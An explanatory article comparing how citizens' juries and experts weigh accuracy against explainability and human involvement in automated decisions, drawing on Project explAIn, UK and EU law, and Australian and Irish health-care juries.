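# Do deliberating publics judge AI decision-making differently from experts?

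## The question, and what a fair comparison would need

Hospitals, police forces, employers, insurers and lenders use computer systems to make decisions about people or to recommend decisions for staff to approve. These systems differ in accuracy, speed, how well anyone can explain their results, and how much human contact they leave in the process. Improving one of these often worsens another. Researchers and regulators have asked members of the public which losses they would accept, in some cases after several days of teaching and discussion, and have put similar questions to professionals. Whether the two groups answer differently matters for value elicitation, which means finding out what people want an AI system to give weight to so that someone can build or govern it accordingly. Whether the public or experts should make the final decision is a separate dispute.

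*Project explAIn* (2019) was a joint project of the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and its national institute for data science and AI, The Alan Turing Institute. It described a hypothetical hospital choosing between three systems for diagnosing strokes. One was 95% accurate and gave no reasons, another was 85% accurate and gave a partial explanation, and the third was 75% accurate and explained every result in full. It also described an imaginary police force choosing between the same three systems to pick offenders for a rehabilitation programme as an alternative to prosecution.

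For every 1,000 patients, the unexplained system gets 50 diagnoses wrong and the fully explained one gets 250 wrong. The choice between them is partly factual, because a trial could show how many of the 250 errors doctors can catch using the explanations. If they caught 200 without overturning any correct diagnoses, the two systems would be equally accurate. If they caught only 100, the hospital would have to decide whether giving every patient reasons is worth 100 extra wrong diagnoses per 1,000, and no trial can measure that. The numbers are the same in the police case, but there an offender whom the system wrongly passes over faces prosecution and, without reasons, has little basis for challenging the decision.

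### Automated decisions and their trade-offs

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that a human makes mainly on its recommendation. ICO guidance gives the example of an insurer that calculates a risk score and bases the premium on it, with nobody exercising judgement in between. The definition includes decisions that a human formally signs, because the person signing may have contributed little. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment tools to the regulator as support for human decision-makers, when in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a court case in which four Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts after the company's systems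 flagged suspected fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention for three of the four, because nobody had heard the drivers and the company had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

Human involvement can mean several things. A doctor may decide with the software's advice, check a decision the software has already made, or deliver the result to the patient. Someone who wants a human to break bad news may be content for a machine to make the diagnosis, so a survey that asks only about "a human in the loop" can group together people who want different things.

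Accuracy is the share of a system's decisions that are correct by an agreed standard. Explainability is how far anyone can trace the reasons for a decision and explain them to the person affected. The two can conflict because the systems that are easiest to trace are simple ones, such as a short list of weighted questions, while a system that combines thousands of inputs may predict better but give no reasons that a patient or doctor could follow. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledge that some experts, including people they consulted, call this a false dichotomy because highly accurate systems can also be explained. The organisers kept the forced choice to see how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation if they did have to choose.

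The other main trade-off is between speed and human contact. A benefits office might decide a claim in a minute by computer, or in three weeks through a caseworker who meets the claimant. The caseworker may notice circumstances that the form has no box for, but the claimant goes three weeks without the money.

### What the law requires in 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation that does use such decisions must let people obtain human intervention, put their view and contest the result. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerns an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. It explains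 that the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, would let a company argue that automation was necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the decision, as Turki explains. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the GDPR's article on automated decisions. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the European Parliament was still debating the package in mid-November, so the existing rules still apply.

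On 5 February 2026, UK law on automated decisions moved from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox puts it in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new articles in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) require organisations to inform people about significant decisions that a system takes alone, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter conditions remain for sensitive data, including health data, so a hospital has less freedom than a lender. Similar provisions elsewhere in UK law cover police work. Draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), says that the explanation must concern the particular decision, including the factors behind it, and that a human reviewer must have the authority to change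 the result.

Most of these duties apply only to decisions that a system makes alone. A stroke system that decided by itself and gave no reasons would be hard to reconcile with them. They no longer apply if a doctor uses the same system but really makes the decision. The law then leaves the hospital to decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation.

### How a public and a body of experts reach a view

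An ordinary survey records people's first answers, and most people have had no reason to think further about stroke software. Mini-publics are meant to produce considered judgements, the views people hold after learning about an issue and discussing it. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. Organisers select members of a population at random, make sure the group resembles that population in characteristics such as gender, education and region, and give the group time to learn about and discuss the issue before it makes recommendations.

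A citizens' jury is a small mini-public, here of 18 to 30 people. Ned Crosby of the Jefferson Center, an American organisation, devised it in 1971. Recruiters use census data to set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and education. They may also balance the group by attitude. For *Project explAIn*, they asked candidates how comfortable they were with fully automated decisions and matched the spread of answers to a national survey. An oversight panel checks the materials for bias. The jurors then hear witnesses, typically some who explain the facts and the law and others who argue for one side. In *Project explAIn*, one witness argued for accuracy and another for explanation. Facilitators run discussions and exercises over several days, the jurors work through the scenarios, and at the end each juror votes and gives reasons. The project's juries in Manchester and Coventry took five days.

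The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll, which is larger and works more like an experiment. Organisers draw a random sample of a hundred or more people and give them a questionnaire at recruitment. The participants receive balanced briefing materials, discuss them in moderated groups of about ten, and agree on questions to put to a panel of competing experts in a plenary session. They then answer the same questionnaire again in private. The result is the change in the spread of individual answers, not a group verdict. Often a control group from the same population answers both questionnaires without joining the discussions.

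Experts also deliberate, but seldom in a form that can be compared with public deliberation. In consensus panels, such as those that write clinical guidelines, members review the research, debate draft statements and amend them until enough members accept them. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, does this remotely. An organiser sends every expert the same questionnaire, collects the answers anonymously, returns a summary with the reasons people gave, and asks again. This repeats until the answers stop changing or agreement passes a threshold. Anonymity keeps senior experts from dominating. Both procedures are designed to produce agreement, so the level of agreement reported is partly a result of the procedure. In both, organisers choose members for their standing and don't claim that they represent a profession.

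Roundtables are the loosest format. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute held three in March 2019: one for data scientists and researchers, one for chief data officers and executives, and one for data protection officers, lawyers and consultants. Private-sector participants filled 43 of the 57 places. A chair asked questions and note-takers recorded the discussion. The published findings are themes without vote counts, so they can't be compared numerically with the juries' votes. Participants also heard and responded to the juries' conclusions. This helped with writing guidance, which was the purpose of the roundtables, but it meant the professionals' views were not independent of the public's.

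### The two-by-two design

A member of the public who has sat on a jury differs from a professional who has filled in a survey both in being a layperson and in having deliberated. To separate the effects of expertise and deliberation, a study would give members of the public and experts the same scenarios, with identical wording and options, and question each group before and after deliberation. Both groups would need the same briefing, witnesses and amount of time. They should meet separately, since laypeople may defer to professionals in a mixed group. The study should also specify which experts it means, because a stroke consultant, a machine-learning researcher and a data protection lawyer know different things.

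The following figures are invented. They give the percentage of each group that prefers the more accurate, unexplained system.

| | Before deliberation | After deliberation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Experts | 55% | 65% | +10 points |
| Experts minus public | 15 points | 5 points | −10 points |

Suppose that deliberation raises support for the accurate system from 40% to 60% among the public and from 55% to 65% among experts. Experts favour the system more than the public does at both stages, by 15 points before deliberation and by 5 points after. But a researcher who has only a jury's final vote (60%) and an ordinary survey of experts (55%) could conclude that the public favours it more, by 5 points. The comparison is misleading because the experts surveyed have not deliberated, which would have raised their support by 10 points. This mistake is easy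 to make because jury votes and expert surveys are the results most often available.

Before-and-after figures can also mislead. If a hospital scandal breaks while the public is deliberating, the news may have caused some of the 20-point change. Researchers can account for this with a control group of members of the public who do not deliberate. If that group moved from 40% to 45% over the same period, the effect of deliberation would be 20 minus 5, or 15 points. This calculation is called difference-in-differences. The experts would need their own control group.

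A fair comparison also needs large enough groups. In a jury of 18, one vote is more than 5 percentage points, so a single juror could account for the whole remaining gap in the example. Even with random samples, each group would need about 720 people for a gap between 60% and 65% to exceed the usual 95% margin of error.

### Why the two groups might differ, or might not

The obvious reason to expect experts and the public to differ is that experts know more. A machine-learning researcher may think the trade-off avoidable, or may know that a system with 95% accuracy in testing can do worse on patients unlike those in its training data. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute concede that their materials arguably overemphasised accuracy and left out how robust the systems were, which may have led jurors to trust the accurate system more than they should. A researcher would have considered robustness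 without being told to. But if the groups differ only in knowledge, good briefing should close most of the gap, and the two-by-two design would show this.

A gap that comes from professional role should be harder to close. The roundtable participants worried that detailed explanations could expose trade secrets, disclose other people's data or help applicants to game the system, and some could not say who in their own organisation was responsible for its automated decisions. These concerns come from having to run such systems. Liability can also shape experts' views. A doctor who acts on an unexplained recommendation may later have to justify it to a patient, an employer or a court, and so has good reason to want an explanation that can be recorded in the patient's notes. A developer with a valuable model to protect has reason to disclose less. So role may well divide experts from one another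 as much as from the public.

A fair comparison would also need to account for how exposed each group is to the decision. Some roundtable participants doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had pictured themselves as the patient with the wrong diagnosis. The organisers accepted that their wording may have encouraged jurors to think from the position of the majority, for whom the system is right. How much exposure differs between experts and the public depends on the scenario. Data scientists can have strokes, as anyone can, but few expect a police force to assess them for rehabilitation.

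But both groups are divided internally. Some roundtable participants thought that an automated decision needs no fuller explanation than a human one would get. Others wanted a higher standard, arguing that people tend to give explanations that flatter themselves and misdescribe how they decided. The jurors in Manchester and Coventry were also split in their votes. In the invented example, after deliberation, a randomly chosen member of the public and a randomly chosen expert would disagree 47% of the time, compared with 48% for two randomly chosen members of the public.

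## Citizens' juries that voted on accuracy against explanation

The *Project explAIn* juries in Manchester and Coventry were asked whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) analysed the jurors' votes and reasons in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. They knew of no earlier study that had asked people to make this trade-off for decisions about themselves. The ICO commissioned the juries with a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester, which was studying public views of AI in healthcare. Two of the four scenarios are medical.

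### What the jurors heard and chose between

The organisers advertised for jurors on a job website and, in Coventry, also on a volunteering site. They chose 18 jurors for each city from 451 applicants and paid each juror £500. They interviewed candidates by telephone to exclude anyone with substantial knowledge of the subject or a conflicting interest. The Jefferson Center, which supplied the facilitators, describes the recruitment as random selection, but 32 of the 36 jurors had applied through the job website.

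Over the first two days, jurors watched a BBC documentary about AI, then heard a statistician on balancing accuracy against explanation and a lawyer on data protection. Andre Freitas, a computer scientist, argued for accuracy, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, argued for explanation. On the third and fourth days, the jurors considered the scenarios. For each one, another computer scientist explained what the systems would do, and someone with first-hand experience of the field spoke in a video interview. The jurors listed each system's advantages and disadvantages in small groups, then voted anonymously and typed in up to three reasons. On the fifth day, they answered general questions and went through a draft of their report.

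Van der Veer and colleagues describe three systems, which were the same in every scenario. The 75% system follows "if-then" rules written by human experts. Anyone can trace its reasoning from start to finish, but it is less accurate than a human expert. The 85% system is a random forest, a type of machine learning that combines many decision trees. It is about as accurate as a human expert, and it can show which inputs matter but not how. The 95% system is a deep neural network, which is more accurate than a human expert but gives no reasons.

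A juror who wanted full reasons therefore had to accept worse decisions than an expert would make. The options also tied each level of explanation to a type of technology, so a juror could have chosen the 75% system because people had written its rules.

In the stroke scenario, the system compares a patient's symptoms, medical history and brain scans with those of earlier patients. Specialists are not always available, and the diagnosis is often made by emergency doctors, who are less accurate. The kidney system sorts people waiting for a transplant by their risk of rejecting the organ and gives priority only to those at low risk. The recruitment system uses the company's existing data to identify the applicants most likely to become high-performing employees and offers them interviews. The criminal justice system selects offenders for rehabilitation from among those charged with minor offences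 that are neither violent nor sexual.

### The votes

| Scenario | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation | Jurors who called an explanation very or fairly important | Average errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 | 64 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 | 61 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 | 144 |
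| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 | 169 |

The first four columns of figures are counts out of 36 from van der Veer and colleagues. The last column, calculated from the votes, gives the number of wrong decisions per 1,000 if each juror's chosen system handled an equal share of the cases. By that measure, the jurors accepted more than twice as many errors in recruitment and criminal justice as in the two medical scenarios.

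For every 1,000 people, the 75% system gives everyone a full explanation but makes 200 more errors than the 95% system, or one extra error for every five people. A juror should prefer the 75% system only if full explanations for five people are worth more than avoiding one error. Someone who chose the 95% system for stroke patients valued one correct diagnosis more than explanations for five patients. The 15 jurors who chose full explanation in the criminal justice case valued five explanations more than one correct decision. The system with partial explanations makes 100 more errors than the 95% system, or one for every ten people.

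The calculation assumes that every error does the same harm and that nobody catches any. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which errors a system makes, and missing a stroke is worse than a false alarm.

A vote shows which system a juror prefers, but not how much accuracy the juror would give up for an explanation. One juror might accept 150 extra wrong diagnoses per 1,000 in return for full explanations and another might accept none, yet both would choose the 95% system over the 75% one. In the votes on kidneys, thirteen jurors called an explanation very or fairly important but only three chose a system that gives one, so at least ten voted for a system without something they considered important. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reanalysed the juries' findings using the concept of ambivalence. The official report shows clear preferences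 for accuracy in some settings, but McGrath argues that the findings might have been different with additional metrics and other forms of explanation.

In criminal justice, full explanation got the most votes but no majority. When jurors are ranked by how much explanation they wanted, the two in the middle both chose the 85% system, which was as accurate as a human expert and gave some reasons. In a run-off, that system would probably have beaten full explanation by 21 votes to 15 and no explanation by 28 to 8, provided that jurors who chose either extreme preferred it to the other extreme. The same system won outright in recruitment, although most of its support there came from Coventry.

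Nobody recorded how the jurors would have voted before deliberating, so the effect of deliberation on their votes is unknown. At recruitment, 23 of the 36 said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improve. According to HERC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a project page from a health research centre in Manchester, jurors worried at first about job losses, hacking and robots taking over, but later saw benefits such as avoiding human error. Their opinion of AI seems to have improved over the week, but that doesn't show whether they wanted explanations more or less than before.

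### The jurors' reasons

In the stroke case, most jurors thought that a correct diagnosis had to come first because treatment and aftercare depend on it. They also valued speed. One juror mentioned evidence that patients seldom ask how their stroke was diagnosed. Jurors who chose the 85% system hoped that a partial explanation would help patients avoid a second stroke. Some jurors worried that doctors might lose their skills, or might trust a highly accurate system even when it was wrong.

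A group in Coventry compared the kidney patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know that they have won but not the order in which the balls came up. The comparison fits the patient who gets the kidney, but the system also denies priority to everyone it rates at medium or high risk, and an explanation would be more useful to those patients. One juror objected that the data would favour people who were already relatively well. Sicker patients seldom receive transplants, so there is little evidence about how many of them would benefit. Jurors were willing to do without an explanation of the match, but they expected a doctor to deliver the decision and answer questions.

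Accuracy seemed less important in recruitment because jurors doubted there was one best person for a job. This is more than a preference for explanation, because without an agreed right answer it is unclear what "95% accurate" means. Jurors also thought better selection would mainly help the recruitment company's reputation. A rejected applicant could use an explanation to improve their next application. Some jurors suspected that company data would carry old prejudices forward, and one pointed out that a measure of who is a "high flyer" leaves out honesty and attitude. Others thought human recruiters were biased too and that a system might correct for this.

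Jurors debated the criminal justice case more passionately than the others. Those who wanted full explanation said it would show offenders what to work on, be more open towards victims and allow a conversation between the offender and the police. Several doubted that any system could judge whether a person will reoffend. Jurors who favoured accuracy argued that a more accurate system would reduce the risk to the public and remove the bias of individual officers. At least one juror may have voted on a misunderstanding. A Manchester juror wrote that the 75% system was as accurate as a human, although the description of the systems puts it below a human expert.

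On the last day the juries discussed AI decisions in general. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute found that no juror thought an explanation was necessary in every context, and only one wanted AI decisions explained where a human would not normally explain theirs. Where people do usually give reasons, most jurors wanted similar reasons from an AI. This principle fits their comment that doctors do not usually explain a stroke diagnosis anyway. But it takes current practice as the standard, so if doctors explain too little now, it would let an AI do the same.

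The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute list several possible causes of the contrast between healthcare and the other scenarios, including urgency, the seriousness of the outcome, the scope for bias, the kind of data and whether the person can change the factors behind the decision. Urgency can't be the whole explanation, because jurors considered speed essential for stroke patients but not for kidney patients and still voted almost identically. People's ability to act on the reasons fits the votes better, since an applicant can gain experience and an offender can change their behaviour, while jurors described the medical factors as largely fixed. The choice of witnesses may also have contributed, because a kidney patient and a stroke support worker spoke for the people affected, while recruiters and criminal justice professionals spoke for the users of the other systems.

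The RSA, a British charity that promotes public debate, ran juries that did not force a choice between accuracy and explanation. According to its *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*, participants worried about a lack of explainability in recruitment, wanted human oversight of decisions in criminal justice, and feared that AI in healthcare would lack empathy. These findings make it less likely that the *Project explAIn* scenarios alone produced the difference between sectors, but they don't confirm how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation.

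### How professionals responded to the verdicts

The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute report that professionals at the ICO's three roundtables generally considered the jurors' requirements modest and achievable, especially in healthcare. They agreed that the need for an explanation depends on the context and that people can use explanations to challenge a decision or change their behaviour. The data scientists added that an explanation should truthfully justify the decision, not just list its causes or misrepresent the reasoning to keep someone happy.

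The professionals disagreed with the jurors about bias. Jurors were concerned about it mainly in recruitment and criminal justice, less so in the kidney system, and not at all in the stroke system. The professionals at the roundtables wanted to use explanations to find bias in every kind of system. This looks like a difference in knowledge. If a witness had pointed out that a stroke system can also be less reliable for some groups of patients, some jurors might have valued explanations more there, or asked for separate accuracy figures for each group.

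Participants also differed on who needs the explanation. Some said that in healthcare it may matter more to the professional than to the patient. The juries voted on how important it is for "an individual" to receive an explanation, but were not asked to vote separately on what doctors should receive. Someone could agree with the 31 jurors who, on the patient's behalf, chose the stroke system that gave no explanation, and still think it unsafe for a doctor to use. Participants also suggested offering explanations at several levels of detail, so people could choose.

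Jurors put great weight on public education. About 40% of their suggestions for building confidence in AI decisions concerned education or awareness, as did six of the ten they ranked highest. The professionals were divided. Some executives wanted only enough education for customers to understand a particular explanation, while others saw value in correcting misconceptions about AI more widely. A participant in the data scientists' roundtable said that people who knew their rights might use them more, and that some organisations would find the extra requests burdensome to answer. Some participants in the roundtable of lawyers and data protection officers thought that more information could confuse people.

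Jurors were more forgiving about cost than some executives were. They gave savings in time, money and staff as reasons for doing without explanations, and several did so even for the private recruiter. Executives said that some organisations claim an explanation is technically impossible when the real obstacle is cost. Overall, roundtable participants did not see technical feasibility as much of a problem. ICO staff were taking notes, so participants had some reason to sound confident about explaining their systems. Even so, many evidently doubted the premise that the jurors had to accept.

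A data scientist who believes that accurate systems can be explained might still choose the 95% accurate system for stroke if requiring explanations led to 200 more errors per 1,000 cases. Without votes from the roundtables, we don't know whether the professionals would have chosen differently from the jurors.

### Whether professionals value explanation more

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that citizens may value explainability in healthcare less than healthcare professionals and researchers often assume. They compare the juries' votes with a survey by Diprose and colleagues, in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI to unexplainable AI. According to *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms at face value*, a study of trust in AI for diagnosing rare diseases, the physicians considered an imaginary calculator that estimated a patient's risk of a blood clot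 in the lung and recommended what to do. Diprose and colleagues wanted to know whether physicians who understood the calculator's output and could explain it to patients were more willing to act on it.

The physicians were not asked to give up any accuracy for the explanation, as van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge. A person can want an explanation when it doesn't reduce accuracy and still refuse one that means 200 more errors per 1,000. At least ten jurors did something similar in the kidney case. If the organisers had offered them two systems that were both 95% accurate, most would presumably also have chosen the one that gave reasons. It is unknown how many of the 88% would have kept their preference if the explainable calculator had been 75% accurate.

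The survey was also about what physicians want from a tool they would use themselves, but the claim is about what professionals assume the public wants. Researchers could test the claim by asking physicians to predict how the jurors voted.

Van der Veer and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the gap. Patients already rely on someone else's judgement, whereas an unexplained system changes the physician's position as the decision-maker. Physicians also have to answer for their decisions. Both reasons are plausible and imply that the two groups were thinking about different explanations, so a physician who wants reasons before acting does not necessarily disagree with a patient who is content with a correct diagnosis.

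The jurors and the physicians differed in expertise, how much they deliberated, and the question they answered. The difference in questions alone could explain the whole gap between the two groups.

Experts are also divided. In interviews reported in *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology*, specialists in machine learning for cancer care generally wanted explainability, partly to resolve conflicts between physicians and algorithms. But two called it overrated and said it could not be achieved without a loss of performance. The philosopher Alex John London argues that, without evidence of offsetting benefits to patients, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice", because less accurate systems harm people. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues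 of Interpretable Medical AI*, note that the juries' votes appear to support London's view that patients care more about whether something works than about how. In the stroke and kidney cases, then, the jurors agreed with some experts but not others.

### Whether accuracy and explanation really conflict

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that the trade-off between accuracy and explanation is a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful features such as age or blood pressure. Once such data is properly prepared, simple models can perform about as well as deep neural networks. They may even do better over time, because developers who can see how a model works can find its mistakes and improve the next version. Hatherley and colleagues report that Rudin would keep unexplained systems out of high-stakes decisions unless their developers had shown that no interpretable model was as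 accurate. Seminar slides from appliedAI give an example close to the criminal justice scenario: a list of three rules matches or beats COMPAS, a commercial system for predicting reoffending.

This objection is stronger for some of the four scenarios than for others. Kidney matching, recruitment and criminal justice mostly use the kind of records Rudin's argument is about. Stroke diagnosis uses brain scans, where deep networks have their greatest advantage, although Rudin and a co-author cite studies in which image systems became interpretable without losing much accuracy. If Rudin is right, the jurors who gave up accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice didn't need to. A conflict between accuracy and explanation is most plausible for stroke diagnosis, where very few jurors wanted to give up accuracy.

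Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested whether accuracy trades off against explainability for people in two real policy settings. They measured explainability by whether people could predict a model's output or identify its most important feature, and by how well people thought they understood the model. They found no direct trade-off, but the supposedly interpretable models were no easier to understand than the opaque ones, and extra information sometimes confused people. This undermines Rudin's remedy as well as the juries' premise. The 75% system's "full explanation" meant that someone could trace every step, but an applicant might read all of its rules and still not know why they had failed.

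London's argument also depends on whether a more accurate system leads to better decisions once a doctor is using it. Hatherley and colleagues argue that it may often not, because specialists tend to reject advice from systems they find opaque. Suppose doctors working alone are right 75% of the time. If they follow the 95% system in a random half of cases and their own judgement in the rest, they will be right 85% of the time, the same as if they always followed the 85% system. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy could itself be a lethal prejudice.

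People can also rely on a system too much. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, because they put in less effort. The accuracy levels happen to match two of the juries' options. The experiment supports the jurors who feared that doctors would stop thinking for themselves, but it did not test explanations. Buijsman reports that common explanation methods, such as showing which features influenced a result, have improved people's decisions little or not at all. Explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check have worked better in a few studies.

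The organisers kept the forced choice partly to find out how much explanations mattered to jurors. It also kept the task simple, and the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute wanted opinions on highly accurate but opaque systems, which they thought were rare in 2019 but likely to spread. These are good reasons for using a forced choice to study values, since a person's answer to an imaginary choice can reveal their priorities, but they are weaker reasons for basing policy on the results. Van der Veer and colleagues argue against a general legal right to explanations, particularly for advanced systems that cannot offer good ones without losing accuracy. But they accept that a simple model sometimes performs equally well, and in those cases the jurors' preference for accuracy is no argument against requiring the simple model.

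By 2026 opaque systems had spread as the organisers expected, but many of them no longer fit the description "no explanation". Large language models write fluent reasons for their own answers, and they can also answer questions about other systems. In *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, clinicians could ask a language model which variables a heart disease risk score used, which patients' data its developers had trained it on, and why it had given a particular prediction. A hospital could now buy something like the 95% system with a readable explanation for every patient, apparently without losing accuracy.

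That explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what actually produced the decision. A model's account of its reasons is itself an output of the model, and it can be plausible without being true. Hatherley and colleagues made a similar point about earlier methods that add an explanation to an opaque system afterwards. Such explanations only approximate the system's calculations, and it may be unclear how closely. In 2026, Buijsman still held that nobody could offer proper explanations of these systems. Explainability requires someone to trace the reasons for a decision as well as state them, so a fluent but unfaithful explanation is not enough.

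An unfaithful explanation would fail for most of the purposes the jurors had in mind. A rejected applicant who is told to get more experience, when the system marked them down for a gap in employment, will work on the wrong thing. An offender who challenges the stated reason will be contesting something that did not affect the decision. A false reason could also hide the bias that jurors hoped explanations would expose. Developers can detect some unfaithful explanations by changing the factor the explanation names and running the case again. If two more years of experience make no difference to the result, lack of experience was probably not the deciding factor. But until an explanation has passed checks like this, the choice between accuracy and explanation in recruitment and criminal justice is much the same as in 2019.

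Buijsman proposes arranging the work so that people seldom have to choose between accuracy and explanation. At one health insurer, a system pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help, so every rejection comes from a person who can explain it. A recruiter could similarly have a system invite the strongest applicants and staff read the other applications. This would meet the jurors' wish for useful feedback without requiring an explainable system, though it would take some of the staff time that automation was meant to save. Staff might also judge applicants more harshly if they know the system has passed them over.

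### The effect on UK guidance

The organisers designed the juries to inform official guidance on explaining AI decisions. Jurors and policymakers discussed the results at a workshop in May 2019, and the ICO published its interim findings in June. Hubbard (2019) wrote for the ICO in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters* that the importance of context was the research's strongest message. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute planned to make context one of the guidance's three principles, alongside transparency and accountability, and to list several types of explanation for organisations to choose from. They also planned to include advice on assigning roles, because roundtable participants had struggled to say who was responsible for automated decisions. According to van der Veer and colleagues, the guidance that followed tells organisations to be transparent and accountable,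 to consider their context, and to reflect on how a system affects individuals and society.

The juries therefore influenced the guidance on how to explain decisions, but the guidance could not exempt hospitals from the law. The UK's tighter conditions on automated decisions apply to health data, so the law is in that respect stricter in healthcare, where the jurors were most willing to accept an unexplained decision.

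## Jury recommendations on health care and public services, beside expert guidance

The jurors in Manchester and Coventry had to choose between three systems that the organisers had designed. Juries in Australia, Ireland and Brussels wrote their own recommendations. Expert panels do too, so these juries are easier to compare with experts. Both groups have also deliberated, which removes one problem with comparing a jury to a survey of doctors. But people can agree on a list of recommendations without agreeing on what to give up when two of them conflict.

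### The Australian jury

Over 18 days in March and April 2023, a jury of thirty people considered under what circumstances, if any, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. As Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) explain in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit recruiter, posted invitations to 6,000 randomly chosen households. An algorithm then picked a group from the 109 eligible replies that resembled the population in gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. The organisers excluded anyone who worked in a clinical job or on AI, and paid each juror $1,015.

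The jurors worked online for the first fifteen days. They read a booklet with four case studies and watched four recorded talks on how AI works, how doctors screen and diagnose now, what AI might improve and what harm it might do. They sent the speakers questions and, after ten days, listed what they still didn't know so the researchers could find material on it. They then spent three days in Sydney drafting fifteen recommendations.

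One of these sets a minimum for accuracy by having regulators approve only systems that perform at least as well as current standard practice. In the British stroke scenario, this would rule out the 75% system wherever specialists make the diagnosis, however full its explanations were. It might pass in a hospital where emergency doctors, who are less accurate, make the diagnosis. The rule would allow both the 85% and the 95% system and wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

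Jurors wanted procedures explained to patients in simple language, and they wanted developers to tell the regulator what a system is for, what data they trained it on and where it fails. They also favoured open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. These measures would make a system's general workings and limits public, but the jurors did not recommend giving reasons for individual diagnoses. A patient could therefore have all of this information and still not know why the system had flagged their scan.

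The jury also did not insist that a human take or check every decision. The University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* reproduces the jury's instructions, which mentioned that some systems can find disease without help from health workers. Jurors worried about losing human contact and about clinicians becoming complacent or losing their skills, and their remedies were training before clinical use and compulsory monitoring. They were more definite about patient choice, wanting patients to be free to accept or refuse AI and to know the alternatives. They also called access to AI in health care a universal right of all Australians.

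For accountability, the jurors proposed a national charter for AI in health care and an independent body to manage it, whose chair would come from outside the health system and have no ties to investors. Hospitals and others would have to report bad outcomes and misuse as well as benefits.

A recommendation needed the support of 24 jurors. Illness had kept two of the thirty away from Sydney, and the other 28 unanimously supported thirteen of the fifteen recommendations. Two jurors had doubts about extending the right of access beyond citizens and residents. Another objected to making diverse training data compulsory, because specialised data might serve some minorities better. Carter and colleagues point out that this juror shared the others' aim of fairness but disagreed about how to achieve it.

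The drafting process partly explains this unanimity. Small groups wrote the recommendations, the whole jury commented and voted, and the groups could then soften anything that had met resistance. For instance, the recommendation on open-source software is only to "encourage and consider" it. By contrast, the British jurors couldn't change the three systems they were given, and they split three ways on criminal justice.

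Fairness was one of the Australian jurors' two most frequent concerns, the other being evaluation, integrity and transparency. The British jurors did not mention bias in the stroke system, while professionals wanted to look for bias everywhere. The Australian result supports the idea that the British jurors didn't know enough about bias to raise it, since laypeople who learned about bias in diagnosis cared about it. But the Australian jurors were also asked directly in their instructions what someone should do about biased algorithms, so they were almost certain to make a recommendation on it.

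### The Irish jury

IPPOSI, a platform that brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, ran the Irish jury from September to December 2024. In *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare*, Saintraint (2025) reports that the jury considered whether Ireland should increase the use of AI in healthcare. IPPOSI received 371 detailed applications, and 24 jurors were selected at random to match census figures. After six online sessions with expert witnesses, the jurors met for a weekend in November and agreed on 19 recommendations. They added six more by online vote in December.

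The jurors believed that AI in healthcare "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them", as The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports. According to RTÉ's *Call for independent regulator of AI's role in healthcare*, they supported early use of low-risk tools that humans monitor. They also wanted patients to have the right to know when AI is involved in their care and, where feasible, to choose diagnosis or treatment without it.

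Monitoring means that a person checks the system's work, while a patient who chooses care without AI wants a person to make the decision. "Alongside humans" could cover either kind of involvement. It could even cover a radiologist who approves each result in a few seconds, the kind of nominal involvement that the court in the Uber case refused to count.

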